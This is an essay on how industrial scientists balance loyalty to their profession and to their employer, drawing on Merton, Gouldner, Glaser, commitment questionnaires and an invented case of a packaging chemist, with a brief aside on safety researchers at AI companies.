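# Professional and organizational commitment among scientists employed in industry

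## The two commitments and the question of independent judgment

Professional commitment is a person's attachment to an occupation or discipline, to its standards and to the other people in it. Organizational commitment is a person's attachment to and identification with their employer. A scientist who works for a company usually has some of each. Since the 1950s sociologists and psychologists have argued about how the two relate, especially about whether strengthening one weakens the other. The underlying practical question is whether ties to researchers outside the company keep a scientist's judgment independent inside it.

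Suppose a chemist at a firm that makes food packaging finds that a softening agent passes from the firm's plastic film into fatty food several times faster than the standard laboratory test predicts. Chemists elsewhere rely on the same test and would want to know. Her managers would rather wait to publish, because the amounts are still within the legal limit, a new product depends on the film, and a paper would give competitors two years of measurements. Nobody has asked her to falsify anything. This invented case is deliberately mild, because the two commitments can conflict even without a scandal.

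### What the discipline expects

The best-known account of why her colleagues elsewhere would expect a paper is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists treat as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Merton located disinterestedness in the institution rather than in scientists' motives. Scientists may want fame or money like anyone else, but the institution makes it in their interest to behave as if they did not. Organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgment until the evidence is in, even on matters that a church, a government or a business would prefer to leave alone.

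The chemist's difficulty comes from the norm of common ownership. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but thought him selfish for doing so. Merton also saw that the norm conflicts with private property in technology, and cited an 1897 American court decision that allowed an inventor to withhold an invention from the public. The chemist's managers could rely on much the same principle of property law, while her case would rest on the custom of her field.

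Merton attributed what he took to be the near absence of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts, who can check one another's results. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest, and his estimate of how rare fraud was now seems too generous. He expected incentives to evade the norms where scientists deal mainly with laypeople and qualified peers lose control over them. He had quacks and totalitarian race theorists in mind, not corporate laboratories, but a scientist whose results go only to her managers has also lost some of this scrutiny. That is the main theoretical reason to think outside ties might matter. The norms describe what scientists approve of, which is not always what they do, and later critics of Merton described "counternorms" that scientists also follow.

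### Whose approval counts

A norm has little influence on someone who does not care what its adherents think. Social scientists use the term reference group for the people whose standards and approval a person uses to judge their own conduct. Herbert Hyman coined the term in a 1942 monograph on how people judge their own status, which he looked back on in *Reflections on Reference Groups* (Hyman, 1960). He insisted that investigators have to find out which group a person looks to and cannot assume it. An investigator who knows where a chemist works, for example, still has to find out whose approval she wants.

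People use reference groups as a standard for measuring themselves and as a source of attitudes and values. Different groups can serve these two purposes. A chemist might compare her salary with those of other employees and take her idea of a sound experiment from the people who review for her journals. The reference can also be a single person. More than half of the subjects in Hyman's original research compared themselves with particular individuals, and for a scientist that individual could well be a former thesis adviser.

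People also borrow standards from groups they have not joined. The encyclopedia article *Reference Groups* (2018) describes "anticipatory socialization", in which someone who hopes to join a group begins to adopt what they believe are its norms. A chemist working for a company may hold herself to academic standards for years if she hopes for a university chair, or start to think like a director if she hopes to run the research division.

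The same article hypothesizes that people's private attitudes reflect their reference group, while the attitudes they express reflect their membership group, because the membership group can reward and punish them. If so, the chemist would still believe that the result belongs in a journal but would say in the meeting that the timing is awkward. If her employer is also her reference group, even her private belief may change. *Reference Groups* describes the combination of the power that comes from identification and the power to reward and punish as "unbeatable".

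### How questionnaires measure the two commitments

Most of the evidence on the two commitments comes from questionnaires, so the choice of questions matters. Porter, Steers and Boulian (1973) gave an early and influential definition of organizational commitment in *Organizational Commitment, Job Satisfaction and Turnover Among Psychiatric Technicians*, a study of which trainees at a hospital would quit. They defined it as belief in the organization's goals and values, willingness to work hard for it, and a wish to remain. The trainees rated 15 statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the average was the score. Typical statements are "I am proud to tell others that I am part of this organization" and "I really care about the fate of this organization", as given in *Organizational Commitment*, a research summary from the Quality Improvement Center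 for Workforce Development (QIC-WD).

Researchers have often measured professional commitment by taking statements about commitment to an organization and changing the noun. Chang and Choi (2007), in *The Dynamic Relation Between Organizational and Professional Commitment*, did this with 204 researchers, all with doctorates, at two Korean electronics firms. Each person rated five statements about the company and the same five about the profession. One was "I do not feel emotionally attached to this company", where agreement lowers the score. A statistical model with two separate attitudes fitted the replies much better than a model with one, so people were not simply giving the same answers twice. Bline, Duchon and Meixner (1991), in *The Measurement of Organizational and Professional Commitment*, reached the same conclusion about an older pair of scales, using data from university faculty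 and government accountants.

The professional scale may not measure the right thing, even though the two scales measure different things. Wang and Armstrong (2001) objected to defining and measuring attachment to a profession as if it were another employer. Much professional life goes on informally and in people's own time, in seminars, online discussions and reading, and the swapped statements cover none of this. A chemist who spends her Sundays reviewing other people's papers could get the same score as one who just likes being a chemist, though only the first has regular dealings with an outside research community. Colledani, Falvo and colleagues (2024), in *Further validation of the KUT*, report the criticism that the organizational scale mixes commitment with job satisfaction and plans to quit.

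QIC-WD's *Occupational Commitment* explains that researchers have used "career", "professional" and "occupational" commitment for the same idea, and that some prefer "occupational" because it also covers work outside the recognized professions.

### Wanting to stay, needing to stay, feeling obliged to stay

A single commitment score doesn't show why a person stays, so the psychologists John Meyer and Natalie Allen distinguished affective commitment (staying because one wants to), continuance commitment (staying because one would lose too much by leaving) and normative commitment (staying because one feels one ought to). One person can have all three at once. Meyer and Allen first developed the model for commitment to an employer, then extended it to occupations with Catherine Smith. In *An evaluation of a three-component model of occupational commitment*, Snape and Redman found support for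 the occupational version among 678 British personnel specialists. The statements below come from *The relation between organizational and professional commitment in case of project workers*, a survey of project workers in India by Dwivedula and Bredillet (2010).

| Form of commitment | Toward the employer | Toward the profession |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to stay (affective) | "Being in this organization is important to my self image." | "I am enthusiastic about being in this profession." |
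| Needing to stay (continuance) | "I have put too much into this organization to consider changing now." | "It would be costly for me to change my profession now." |
| Feeling obliged to stay (normative) | "I am in this organization because of a sense of loyalty to the organization." | "I feel a responsibility to this profession to continue in it." |

The form of a scientist's organizational commitment may matter more for independent judgment than its overall strength. A chemist who loves the firm may come to see a problem with a product the way the firm does, while one who stays because she cannot afford to leave may see the problem clearly and keep quiet.

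*A test of the relationship between affective and continuance commitment* (1993) reports that statements about needing to stay with an organization separate into two sets, one about what a person would sacrifice by leaving and one about how few alternatives there are. The second set comes close to describing the lack of an exit option, meaning a realistic chance to leave for comparable work elsewhere. People who stood to lose more by leaving also became more attached to the organization, which the study interpreted as self-justification. If that is right, generous pay that an employee forfeits on departure could both discourage her from resigning and make her fonder of the company, which could affect her judgment.

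### What a correlation can and cannot tell

Whether the two commitments go together can be measured with a correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. At +1, a higher score on one scale always goes with a proportionately higher score on the other. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. In the Indian survey, wanting to stay in the profession and needing to stay in it correlated at −.34, so people who wanted to stay tended to feel less need to. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, here about 12 percent.

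Questionnaires are imprecise, and imprecision makes correlations look weaker than they are. Trafimow (2016), in *The attenuation of correlation coefficients*, explains why. Part of any score is luck, such as a careless answer or a bad morning. A reliable test is one on which people would get about the same score if they took it twice, and researchers express this as a number up to 1. The more luck there is in two sets of scores, the less they can track each other, whatever the relation between the underlying attitudes. If one knows how reliable both measures are, one can estimate what the correlation would be without the luck:

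corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

In Trafimow's example, two measures each have a reliability of .7, which psychologists regard as barely acceptable, and their observed correlation is .56. Dividing .56 by the square root of .7 × .7, which is .7, gives a corrected correlation of .80. The correction is smaller for Chang and Choi's data. They found a correlation of .17 between the two commitments, with reliabilities of .88 for the organizational scale and .69 for the professional one, and the formula raises it only to about .22.

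The correction assumes that the errors on the two measures are unrelated. But when the same person rates near-identical statements about company and profession in one sitting, a good or bad mood can push both scores in the same direction and produce part of the observed correlation, which the correction then magnifies.

A more basic limit is that a correlation describes a group of people at one time. Commitment to chemistry and commitment to the firm could be strongly positively correlated among the packaging firm's scientists, and the chemist with the awkward result could still have to go against either her profession's standards or her employer's wishes this month. Psychologists have a separate term, organizational-professional conflict, for an employee's sense that the employer's demands clash with the standards of the profession.

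### Three parts of independent judgment

A scientist is independent when she forms a view by the standards of her discipline, she can state it, and it affects what her employer does. Independence is distinct from both professional and organizational commitment.

The chemist could fail at any of these points. She might find the firm's doubts about her sample size more convincing than she would if the firm had welcomed her result. She might keep her view but be unable to get a paper, or even a frank memo, past her managers. Or she might publish, and the firm might still sell the film unchanged. She could also succeed at one point and fail at another. If the firm reformulated the film because of her memo but never let her publish, her judgment would have changed the product, but the rest of the field would still trust a bad test. Evidence about one point is therefore weak evidence about the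 others, and a survey that finds scientists devoted to their discipline bears mostly on the first.

The same question now arises about safety researchers at the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They can examine models before release, along with training methods and test results that outsiders may never see. Governments, customers and academic researchers therefore depend partly on them to learn how dangerous a system is, but the company that sells the system pays their salaries. Many of them also belong to a research community that includes people at universities, nonprofit organizations and rival companies.

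Opinions differ on what a professional community outside the company can do for industrial scientists. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who in 1957 divided employees into "cosmopolitans" oriented to their field and "locals" oriented to their employer, thought that the two loyalties tend to compete. Other researchers hold that both can grow together, especially where the organization supports the work that professionals value. Some argue, more hopefully, that outside colleagues protect a scientist's judgment because they check her work, give her a reputation of her own and can offer her another job. Skeptics reply that colleagues' esteem gives her no leverage over her employer, and that employees can resist an employer only with enforceable powers like those of a licensed profession, which the law restricts to people who can lose their licence for misconduct. Another objection is that in AI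 the outside community itself depends on the labs for money, jobs and access to models, so it may not be independent enough to protect a scientist's judgment.

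## The view that the two loyalties compete

Gouldner gave the idea of competing loyalties its standard form in *Cosmopolitans and Locals*, a two-part article published in 1957 and 1958. He treated cosmopolitans, who are committed to their profession, and locals, who are loyal to their employer, as largely different people. On this view, a chemist hired for her standing in the field will probably leave for a better laboratory. If the company does win her loyalty, she may stop keeping up with chemistry after some years.

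### Merton's town

Gouldner took the terms "local" and "cosmopolitan" from Merton, who had used them for influential residents of a town he called Rovere. *The Local-Cosmopolitan Dimension of Individual Value Orientation* (Warden, 1964), a master's thesis that reviews the work of both men, describes Merton's locals as people who had mostly been born in or near Rovere, or had lived there for many years, and who did not want to move. His cosmopolitans had arrived recently, had lived in several other places and were willing to move again. Both groups followed the news but paid attention to different parts of it. When they considered the same event, locals thought about what it meant for Rovere, while cosmopolitans put it in a wider context.

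Merton wrote that the cosmopolitan "resides in Rovere but lives in the Great Society", meaning the world beyond the town. Yet the cosmopolitan kept some interest in Rovere, and people there listened to him. Merton was describing two ways of being influential in one place, and neither required disloyalty to it. He also denied that schooling or occupation produced the difference, because he found both types among professionals with the same kind of education. Later writers on industry often forgot this and came close to treating scientists as cosmopolitans by nature.

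### Manifest and latent roles

Gouldner's main subject was latent roles, not loyalty. He thought sociologists who studied organizations paid attention almost entirely to manifest roles, the expectations attached to identities that everyone agrees are relevant, such as professor or dean. He wanted them to study latent roles too, the expectations attached to identities that members consider irrelevant or improper to take into account but that still affect behavior. Age and sex are obvious examples. Two people with the same job title may behave differently because of their latent roles, while a dean and a lecturer who share one may behave alike. Gouldner proposed that "cosmopolitan" and "local" were latent identities.

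A podcast episode on the article, Talking About Organizations' *Manifest & Latent Roles*, gives the example of staff who take a job applicant to dinner. They act as hosts and represent the organization, although neither task belongs to their official position. The presenters also complain that Gouldner did not always keep manifest and latent roles apart, and his cosmopolitans show why that is difficult. A firm that advertises for a polymer chemist knows that the woman it hires will care about polymer chemistry, so her commitment to her skills is hardly latent. The firm may not know whose opinion of her chemistry matters to her, and would not put that in a job description.

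### The survey at Co-op College

Gouldner tested his proposal on 125 people who taught, did research or worked in administration at a private liberal arts college, which he called Co-op College. The college had about 1,000 students and 130 faculty members and was in a community of fewer than 5,000 people. According to Warden, the sample included nearly all the staff.

None of these people were industrial scientists. The college had no product to sell and no results to keep from competitors, and it paid many of them partly for scholarship. The two loyalties separated even without commercial secrecy to force them apart, which arguably makes the study more impressive. But a professor torn between her students and her discipline is in a different position from a chemist whose managers want to hold back a paper, so it is safer to treat Co-op College as evidence about conflicts like the professor's.

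*Another Round of Cosmopolitans* (Livingston, 2017) lists three criteria that separated locals from cosmopolitans: loyalty to the employing organization, commitment to specialized role skills, and whether a person's reference group is inside or outside the organization. Locals are high on loyalty, low on commitment to skills, and likely to look inside the organization for their standards, while cosmopolitans are the opposite on all three.

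Gouldner measured each criterion with a Guttman scale, a set of statements ordered so that anyone who accepts a strong one should also accept all the weaker ones. A hypothetical loyalty scale begins with "I would turn down a slightly better job elsewhere" and ends with "I would turn down a much better job elsewhere". A person's score is the point at which they stop agreeing. Later commitment questionnaires average the answers instead.

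If each of the three criteria can be high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and Gouldner named only two of them. A professor who is loyal to the college and also devoted to her field has no name in the scheme. Gouldner did include an intermediate group, and Glaser (1963), who argued that a scientist can be both cosmopolitan and local, noticed mixed types in Gouldner's tables that Gouldner does not discuss in the text. Low loyalty is part of the definition of a cosmopolitan, so it is not a finding about cosmopolitans. The view that the loyalties compete needs evidence that most people fall into the two named combinations and few into the other six. Later tests of Gouldner's scale are relevant to this question.

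Gouldner's more interesting results concern behavior he had not used to define the types. At Co-op College, influence over policy rose steadily from the cosmopolitan end of the range toward the local end, then dropped sharply among the most extreme locals. Participation in committees and councils followed the same pattern. This matters for independent judgment because the people who looked outward tended to have less say than their moderately local colleagues, and a view formed by outside standards is of limited use if the person who holds it has no say.

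The curve could have other explanations. The sample mixed administrators with teachers, and an administrator's job may bring both more influence and more reason to identify with the college. Influence may also produce loyalty, as people warm to an institution that listens to them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities.

Locals also relied more than cosmopolitans on formal rules to solve problems, a tendency Gouldner called "rule tropism". The difference remained when he compared people with equal influence. Locals who had little influence relied on rules more than locals who had a lot, while influence made no difference to how cosmopolitans felt about rules. Perhaps locals with little influence use rules as a substitute for it, whereas cosmopolitans care less about getting their way inside the organization.

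The social differences were weaker. Locals were slightly more sociable and tended to choose other locals for company, but cosmopolitans showed little or no preference for one another. The most extreme locals were clearly older than the most extreme cosmopolitans, and cosmopolitans as a group had more formal education. Cosmopolitans were less likely to regard labor unions as "outside" organizations or to criticize them for being outsiders. They also got most of their intellectual stimulation from outside the college and felt that few people there shared their interests, but this adds little because it is nearly the same as having an outer reference group.

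### Four kinds of local and two kinds of cosmopolitan

Gouldner thought that a division into two was too crude, so he ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of answers that tend to go together. He found six, and Warden describes the type of person each one represents.

Four of them are locals. The "dedicated" believe in the distinctive values of their organization and put agreement on those values ahead of individual differences. "True bureaucrats" are more attached to the place than to its values. They will adjust its principles to suit the surrounding community if that keeps critics away, and they try to protect it with authority and formal rules. Members of the "homeguard" are loyal to one part of the organization, often because of their family or personal history with it. At Co-op College they were disproportionately women. The "elders" are the oldest and longest-serving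 members, and they judge the organization by what it used to be.

The cosmopolitans are either "outsiders" or "empire builders". Outsiders have little loyalty to the organization or its values, do not plan to stay, and measure themselves against people elsewhere. Empire builders share much of this independence but are committed to their own department or specialized role. They have a place in the organization's formal structure but little in its informal life.

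These names make the factors sound like six kinds of person, but a factor is a pattern in a set of answers, and the same person can score high on several. Answers from 125 people at one college are also weak evidence for six patterns, and they give little reason to expect the same six in a corporate laboratory.

The distinctions among locals are still worth keeping because they complicate the idea that loyalty to the employer works against professional standards. Suppose the packaging firm prides itself on knowing more about food safety than anyone else. A dedicated manager might support the chemist's paper out of loyalty, because publishing such work is what the firm is supposed to do. A true bureaucrat would worry about bad publicity and want to wait. But if chemists elsewhere began to ask why the firm was silent, he might become the most eager to publish, since his aim is to avoid outside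 criticism. Both managers could score high on organizational commitment, so their scores would not predict whether either would support publication.

### Why an organization wants both

Gouldner argued more broadly that a modern organization needs both loyalty and expertise, and that these needs are in tension. Locals mainly supply the loyalty and cosmopolitans the expertise. An organization that promotes people for their loyalty will sometimes pass over its best specialist. If it promotes the specialist, it gives authority to someone whose idea of good work comes from outside the organization and who may leave within two years. An organization that hired only one type would lack what the other provides. Even Glaser, who disagreed with Gouldner about scientists, thought that Gouldner had made this point forcefully and that it could explain a good deal about research organizations.

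An employer accepts a chemist's attachment to other chemists in order to get her knowledge, a reason that doesn't depend on respect for independent judgment. It would presumably tolerate less of that attachment if the knowledge were easier to get, for example when many equally good chemists are looking for work.

### From the college to the corporate laboratory

Before Gouldner published, Herbert Shepard borrowed the two terms from Merton and suggested in *Nine Dilemmas in Industrial Research* (1956) that the staff of an industrial laboratory was likely to split into cosmopolitans and locals. Marcson (1960), in *The scientist in American industry*, similarly divided laboratory staff into the professionally oriented and the organizationally oriented. Research administrators recognized the division too. Hollis Peter reported that participants in a series of seminars about running research organizations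 spent part of the first two discussing it.

This literature supports the view that the two loyalties compete, but it may reflect management's perspective. Glaser observed that the distinction between cosmopolitans and locals was used to understand management's problems, such as high turnover. The cosmopolitan appeared as a "problem person" and the local as a "good employee". Scientists making their own classification might have located the problem elsewhere.

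The basic disagreement was over goals. Shepard gave the scientist the motto "How much do we know about this?" and the businessman the motto "What is the value of this to the company?" The packaging chemist and her managers could therefore disagree even if both were acting sensibly. She would want to repeat her measurements with other foods and at other temperatures, because nobody yet knows why the standard test gives the wrong answer. The managers already know that the amounts are legal, and another six months of work would not increase film sales.

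Disagreement over goals leads to disagreement over supervision. A manager who controls the budget can decide which problems the laboratory works on, while a scientist's training leads her to think that people who understand the problem should choose it. Incentives also differ, because a discipline rewards good work with recognition from other specialists, while a company can offer money and promotion. For a long time, promotion usually meant managing people and giving up most of one's research. Publication connects these disputes, because other specialists can't credit work they haven't seen, and the company may have paid for the work in order to know something its competitors don't.

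The argument so far shows that a scientist in industry will have some conflict at work, but not why she would end up with one loyalty instead of two. The best explanation involves careers. Glaser, drawing on Kornhauser, described the industrial cosmopolitan as someone always looking for a better professional position, with little loyalty to keep him from leaving, and added that staying too long in industry can damage a career in science. Suppose one chemist spends five years publishing and another spends them getting a production line to work. The first has built a reputation that any laboratory can value, while much of what the second has learned is useful only to her present employer. The first receives outside offers and has less reason to care what her managers think. The second has more to lose by leaving, and the 1993 study of affective and continuance commitment found that people in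 that position also tend to become more attached to the organization. A small difference in how two people spend their early years could therefore grow into a large difference in loyalty, without either of them deciding to put profession or employer first.

This argument is stronger than one about personality types, and it explains why the view has lasted. It also implies that the result depends on the job market, which Gouldner's scheme leaves out. Glaser cites a comparison of caseworkers and nurses by Peter Blau and Richard Scott (1962). They concluded that professionals become local when their own organization offers a professional career and competing organizations offer few openings, which implies that some locals have no better job to go to.

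Warden analyzed interviews with 327 employees of a chemical firm that employed roughly half of the male workforce in a Midwestern city of about 27,000 people. Ninety-five were professionals, mostly chemists and engineers, and the rest were technicians and skilled or semi-skilled workers. The professionals were more cosmopolitan than the others. Cosmopolitans were typically in their early thirties or younger, had college degrees and had come to the city fairly recently.

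Among the professionals, the cosmopolitans tended to define success as high achievement at work and unselfish service to the community, and many identified with others in their occupation. Professional locals more often defined success as security and standing in the city. These differences resemble Gouldner's, and Warden found them among working industrial chemists. However, many of her comparisons concern ties to the city, such as length of residence and plans to stay, and a 28-year-old newcomer may lack those ties without feeling disloyal to the company. The cosmopolitans also counted community service as part of success, which fits poorly with the view that they were only temporary residents.

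### How companies accommodated scientists

The companies that sociologists studied did much more than choose which type of scientist to hire, which is nearly all a company could do if the two loyalties simply competed. Kornhauser's *Scientists in industry: Conflict and accommodation* (1962) describes a "mixed type" of scientist who is oriented to both company and profession and takes an interest in getting technical results used. Glaser thought this accommodation seemed to favor the company. That judgment makes sense, because the mixed scientist keeps her professional skills and contacts but has accepted the company's view of what they are for.

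The best-known way to accommodate both loyalties is the dual career ladder. A company with a single ladder can promote a successful chemist only by making her a manager, which takes her away from research and into work she may do badly. With two ladders, she can instead rise through technical grades, such as senior scientist and research fellow, that are supposed to match management grades in pay and status. The system is meant to let scientists advance in the company by doing work that also earns them respect outside it.

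A dual ladder addresses the dispute over incentives but not most of the others. The packaging chemist could reach the top technical grade, with a salary equal to a director's, and still need the director's permission to publish. Managers normally keep authority over budgets and products. Because a scientist on the technical ladder no longer has to give up research to be promoted, the ladder may help her keep her own standards without giving her any more power to act on them. If scientists notice that managers make all the important decisions, the ambitious ones will still want to move into management.

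Companies could also change how they supervised scientists. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* recommends a middle course between close direction and complete autonomy. Under this approach, managers would talk to scientists often, involve them in decisions, and rely on informal relationships and "colleague authority", the kind that one specialist has with another. The scientists then largely police themselves. This is still a form of control, which the article calls "normative managerial control", though it is surely more pleasant than taking orders. A chemist who would argue with an order to delay her paper may find it harder to resist a respected senior colleague who wonders aloud whether the data are ready. The firm would then be influencing how she forms her opinion, rather than only restricting whether she can state it.

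*Work roles and careers of R&D scientists* (2005) argues that firms have more recently tried to ease the tension between science and business by building "extended" internal labor markets that reach into the universities they collaborate with. This has created a hybrid scientific community across the two sectors. Its members do not have to choose between an inside and an outside audience as sharply as Gouldner's types imply, because some of the same people belong to both. It is unclear, though, whether those people are still outsiders enough to judge independently.

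### An industrial laboratory with little strain

Accommodations like these might explain a result that does not fit the competing-loyalties view well. In *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations*, La Porte (1965) looked in an industrial research laboratory for seven sources of strain that one might expect between scientists and managers, and found only two.

La Porte gave three reasons for the absence of strain. The laboratory kept its major functions separate, which presumably gave scientists and managers fewer occasions to overrule each other. The two groups also had similar backgrounds and attitudes. Finally, the organization could neutralize the restrictions that outside demands would otherwise have placed on the research.

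Similar backgrounds among managers and scientists can help or harm independent judgment. If the managers think like scientists, the packaging chemist has a boss who understands why a faulty test matters. But if the scientists have come to think like managers, she may never raise the matter. There would be few arguments in either case, so the absence of strain can't show that professional standards prevailed.

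*Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* ends with two hypotheses. The first is that managers of large research organizations modify the usual bureaucratic methods because they depend on their scientists. This fits Gouldner's point about expertise, and it suggests that scientists' freedom inside a company rests partly on how hard they would be to replace. The second is that managers absorb much of the uncertainty facing the organization, so its situation seems more stable to scientists than to management. A chemist can then make her measurements undisturbed, but she may also know very little about what the company plans to do with the film, which makes it harder for her results to affect the decision.

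La Porte studied only one laboratory, which is not enough to refute a general theory, and he looked at friction between two groups rather than the loyalties of individual scientists. Friction would also be low in a laboratory whose cosmopolitans had all left. But two of his three explanations concern how the organization worked, and would apply whatever types of people it had hired. If a company can remove most of the expected strain by arranging the work differently, then at least some of the conflict Shepard and Marcson described came from the arrangements in the laboratories they knew, and scientists elsewhere might not have to choose between the two loyalties.

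## The view that the two loyalties can rise together

Two years before La Porte's study, Glaser examined the loyalties of individual scientists at an organization whose aims were similar to their own. He concluded that the most dedicated researchers there were both cosmopolitan and local. Gouldner apparently did not object to this correction, since Glaser thanks him for his encouragement.

On a single scale from cosmopolitan to local, a chemist can't move toward her profession without moving away from her employer. On two separate scales, her score on one doesn't determine her score on the other, and only evidence can show whether the two tend to rise together. Two scales seem closer to ordinary experience. Her hours are limited, so time spent reviewing other people's papers is time the firm doesn't get, but people don't have a fixed amount of attachment to divide. One loyalty can even strengthen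 the other. If the firm gives her good instruments, able colleagues and permission to publish, she has reasons as a chemist to be fond of it.

### Glaser's medical researchers

Glaser used questionnaires that all 332 resident researchers at a large government medical research organization had filled in during 1952. The organization existed to do basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake. Because the data were old and not his own, he had to build his measures from the questions the survey contained.

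Glaser measured motivation by how important the researchers had said it was to be free to carry out their own ideas and to contribute to basic scientific knowledge. He counted people as highly motivated if they gave both the top rating, "utmost", as 186 (56 percent) did. He grouped everyone else together, including 89 people who had given the top rating to only one.

Three months after the survey, colleagues assessed each person's current research for qualities such as originality, rigor and usefulness to others. The share with high assessments was 19 percentage points larger among the highly motivated. Motivation also went with recognition. The share who were highly motivated was 19 points larger among researchers who thought that their chief judged their work accurately and that they always got proper credit in papers. Glaser saw a circle in which good research brings recognition, recognition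 keeps up motivation, and motivation produces more good research. But he measured recognition by how people felt about it, and enthusiastic researchers may just be more inclined to feel fairly treated.

The circle could still have been bad for the employer if motivated scientists had made time for their research by neglecting everything else. Their own professional work took up a median of 29.8 hours a week, and they also had services to perform for colleagues, meetings to attend and administrative duties. Glaser therefore compared the working weeks of the two groups, adding one kind of activity at a time:

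| Activities counted | How much larger the share working long hours was among the highly motivated |
|---|---|
| Own research | 15 percentage points |
| Plus other productive professional work, such as services for others | 14 points |
| Plus meetings, seminars, reading and wider contacts | 21 points |
| Plus all other organizational activities (the whole week) | 17 points |

The highly motivated worked longer weeks overall, and they evidently did not make time for research by cutting back on other work for their employer. Glaser called them both hard-working investigators and "hard-working organizational men". The second description goes a little beyond the figures. Each row includes the hours in the rows above it, so a scientist who did six extra hours of research and an ordinary amount of administration would also have a long week. The difference even narrowed slightly when Glaser added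 the purely organizational activities.

Other answers fit his interpretation better. The survey asked how much time people spent on tasks that someone else could do or that nobody needed to do, and the highly motivated tended to report less than the others. More of them had a strong sense of belonging to the organization and wanted an important job in it. They were also more interested in outside contacts as sources of information, and in moving to a university if that became necessary, but they were no more likely to be planning a move. This combination fits poorly with Gouldner's scheme, in which people who take their standards from outside the organization are also the ones ready to leave.

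The highly motivated scientists were more interested in supervising other scientists than in running the organization. They may have had a lot of influence over experiments but little over policy, so their loyalty to both profession and employer is not evidence that their judgment affected what the organization did.

Glaser wrote that he was "only suggesting, not testing", and he relied on small differences that were all in the same direction. He also inferred loyalty largely from effort, although people work long hours out of ambition too.

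### Shared goals and high motivation

Glaser argued that scientists combine both loyalties when the organization's goal is compatible with the goal of science, which he took to be the advance of knowledge, and when they are highly motivated to pursue it. Otherwise, he argued, they divide into two camps. He did not think Gouldner's followers were wrong about the laboratories they had studied.

The promotion procedure at the medical organization illustrates how professional and organizational goals were compatible there. A board read a sample of each candidate's publications, questioned past and present supervisors, and considered the candidate's reputation in the field and ability in non-scientific work. A paper that impressed outside specialists therefore helped its author's chances of promotion. A good position in turn gave her the facilities to write more papers, so she could want a career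 in the organization for the same reasons she wanted one in science.

Shepard and the others had written about scientists in general, but Glaser found the dual loyalty among the most motivated. Motivation matters because a researcher with little interest in advancing knowledge has less reason to value an employer for letting her do it.

Glaser thought that industry often fails to provide shared goals because scientific and commercial aims clash, as Shepard had described. He conceded that devotion to both profession and organization "tends to be" incompatible for scientists in industry. But one of his footnotes quotes a contrary view from Robert Avery, who wrote in 1960 about how industrial laboratories shape new recruits. Avery thought that the typical technical employee does not commit himself wholly to either side and tries to get what advantages he can from both. This employee sounds less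 devoted than Glaser's medical researchers, but he may be more common in companies.

Glaser also considered what would happen if the goals stopped matching. Researchers at the medical organization were already uneasy about suggestions that applied research might become an official goal alongside basic research. If the organization began to emphasize applied work, he expected some of those most committed to basic research to give up their local loyalty and become a distinct group of cosmopolitans. Others might lose a little motivation and develop a new dual loyalty, to the employer and to applied research in their field. The organization would then lose the benefits he had described and have the problems, such as high turnover, that Shepard had found in industry.

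He offered these as hypotheses and had no data from before and after such a change. If he was right, an employer that changes its purpose can turn its most loyal scientists into outsiders. The scientists who adapt would resemble Kornhauser's mixed type. They would be harder to notice, because a survey taken after the change would still show them as committed to both their field and their employer.

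### Tests of Gouldner's scale

Later researchers mostly used factor analysis to examine whether "cosmopolitan" and "local" are opposite ends of one scale. If they are, people who agree with statements favoring the profession should reject statements favoring the employer, and all the answers should form a single factor, whereas two separate loyalties should produce two factors.

For one of the larger tests, *Cosmopolitan-Local* (1971), Patterson sent a questionnaire to all full-time faculty at three universities in the American Midwest and one in Canada, and got 1,949 usable replies. Five statements measured the local orientation and five the cosmopolitan one, scattered among dozens of others so that respondents would not notice the pattern. He analyzed each university separately and found two factors at all four, one for each orientation. At two of the universities he also found a third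 factor that mixed statements from both sets, as he had predicted would happen where local circumstances made the loyalties interact.

With two scales there are at least four types of professional, as in this version of his scheme:

| | Weak attachment to employer | Strong attachment to employer |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong attachment to profession** | Cosmopolitan | Both |
| **Weak attachment to profession** | Neither | Local |

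Gouldner's scale has no place for a chemist who works for the salary and is committed to neither her profession nor her employer. Putting her in the middle would group her with a colleague who is strongly committed to both, though the two would probably behave differently if a manager asked them to hold back a paper.

Patterson's result is good evidence against a single scale, but weaker evidence that the two loyalties are unrelated. He used principal components analysis, which in its standard form produces uncorrelated factors regardless of the data, so the loyalties could still rise or fall together somewhat. His universities also resemble Glaser's medical organization more than they resemble a company, because a university usually wants its professors to be known in their fields.

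*The relationship between cosmopolitan-local orientation and job performance* (London, Cheney and Tavis, 1976) is a more useful test here because it covers private firms. It studied 150 technical employees at three architectural firms and again found two independent dimensions. Co-workers gave employees with a stronger local orientation better ratings on how they did their tasks. The more cosmopolitan employees had a reputation for impressing others, but supervisors also rated them higher for keeping to the prescribed working hours, which would be surprising if they had no loyalty to the firm. *Operationalizing the Moskos institution-occupation model* adapted Gouldner's measure for the US Air Force. Its eight statements about military and civilian life also separated into two independent dimensions, one for attachment to the military as an institution and one for treating service as an occupation.

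Some tests supported Gouldner, at least in part. Berger and Grimes (1973), in *Cosmopolitan-local*, studied faculty at American business schools. Their findings supported Gouldner's original conception, according to Harr's (1999) review of this literature in *The Relationship Between Cosmopolitan-local Orientation and Job Satisfaction Among Admissions Personnel*. Berger and Grimes also failed to reproduce the factors that Goldberg had reported in 1965, in a study that had sided with Glaser. A year later, Flango and Brumbaugh surveyed 813 faculty members in Pennsylvania and recovered five of Gouldner's six subtypes "in some fashion", as Harr puts it. The missing subtype was the empire builder, the cosmopolitan committed to his own department. Flango and Brumbaugh thought different methods of analysis might explain why their dimensions did not quite match Gouldner's.

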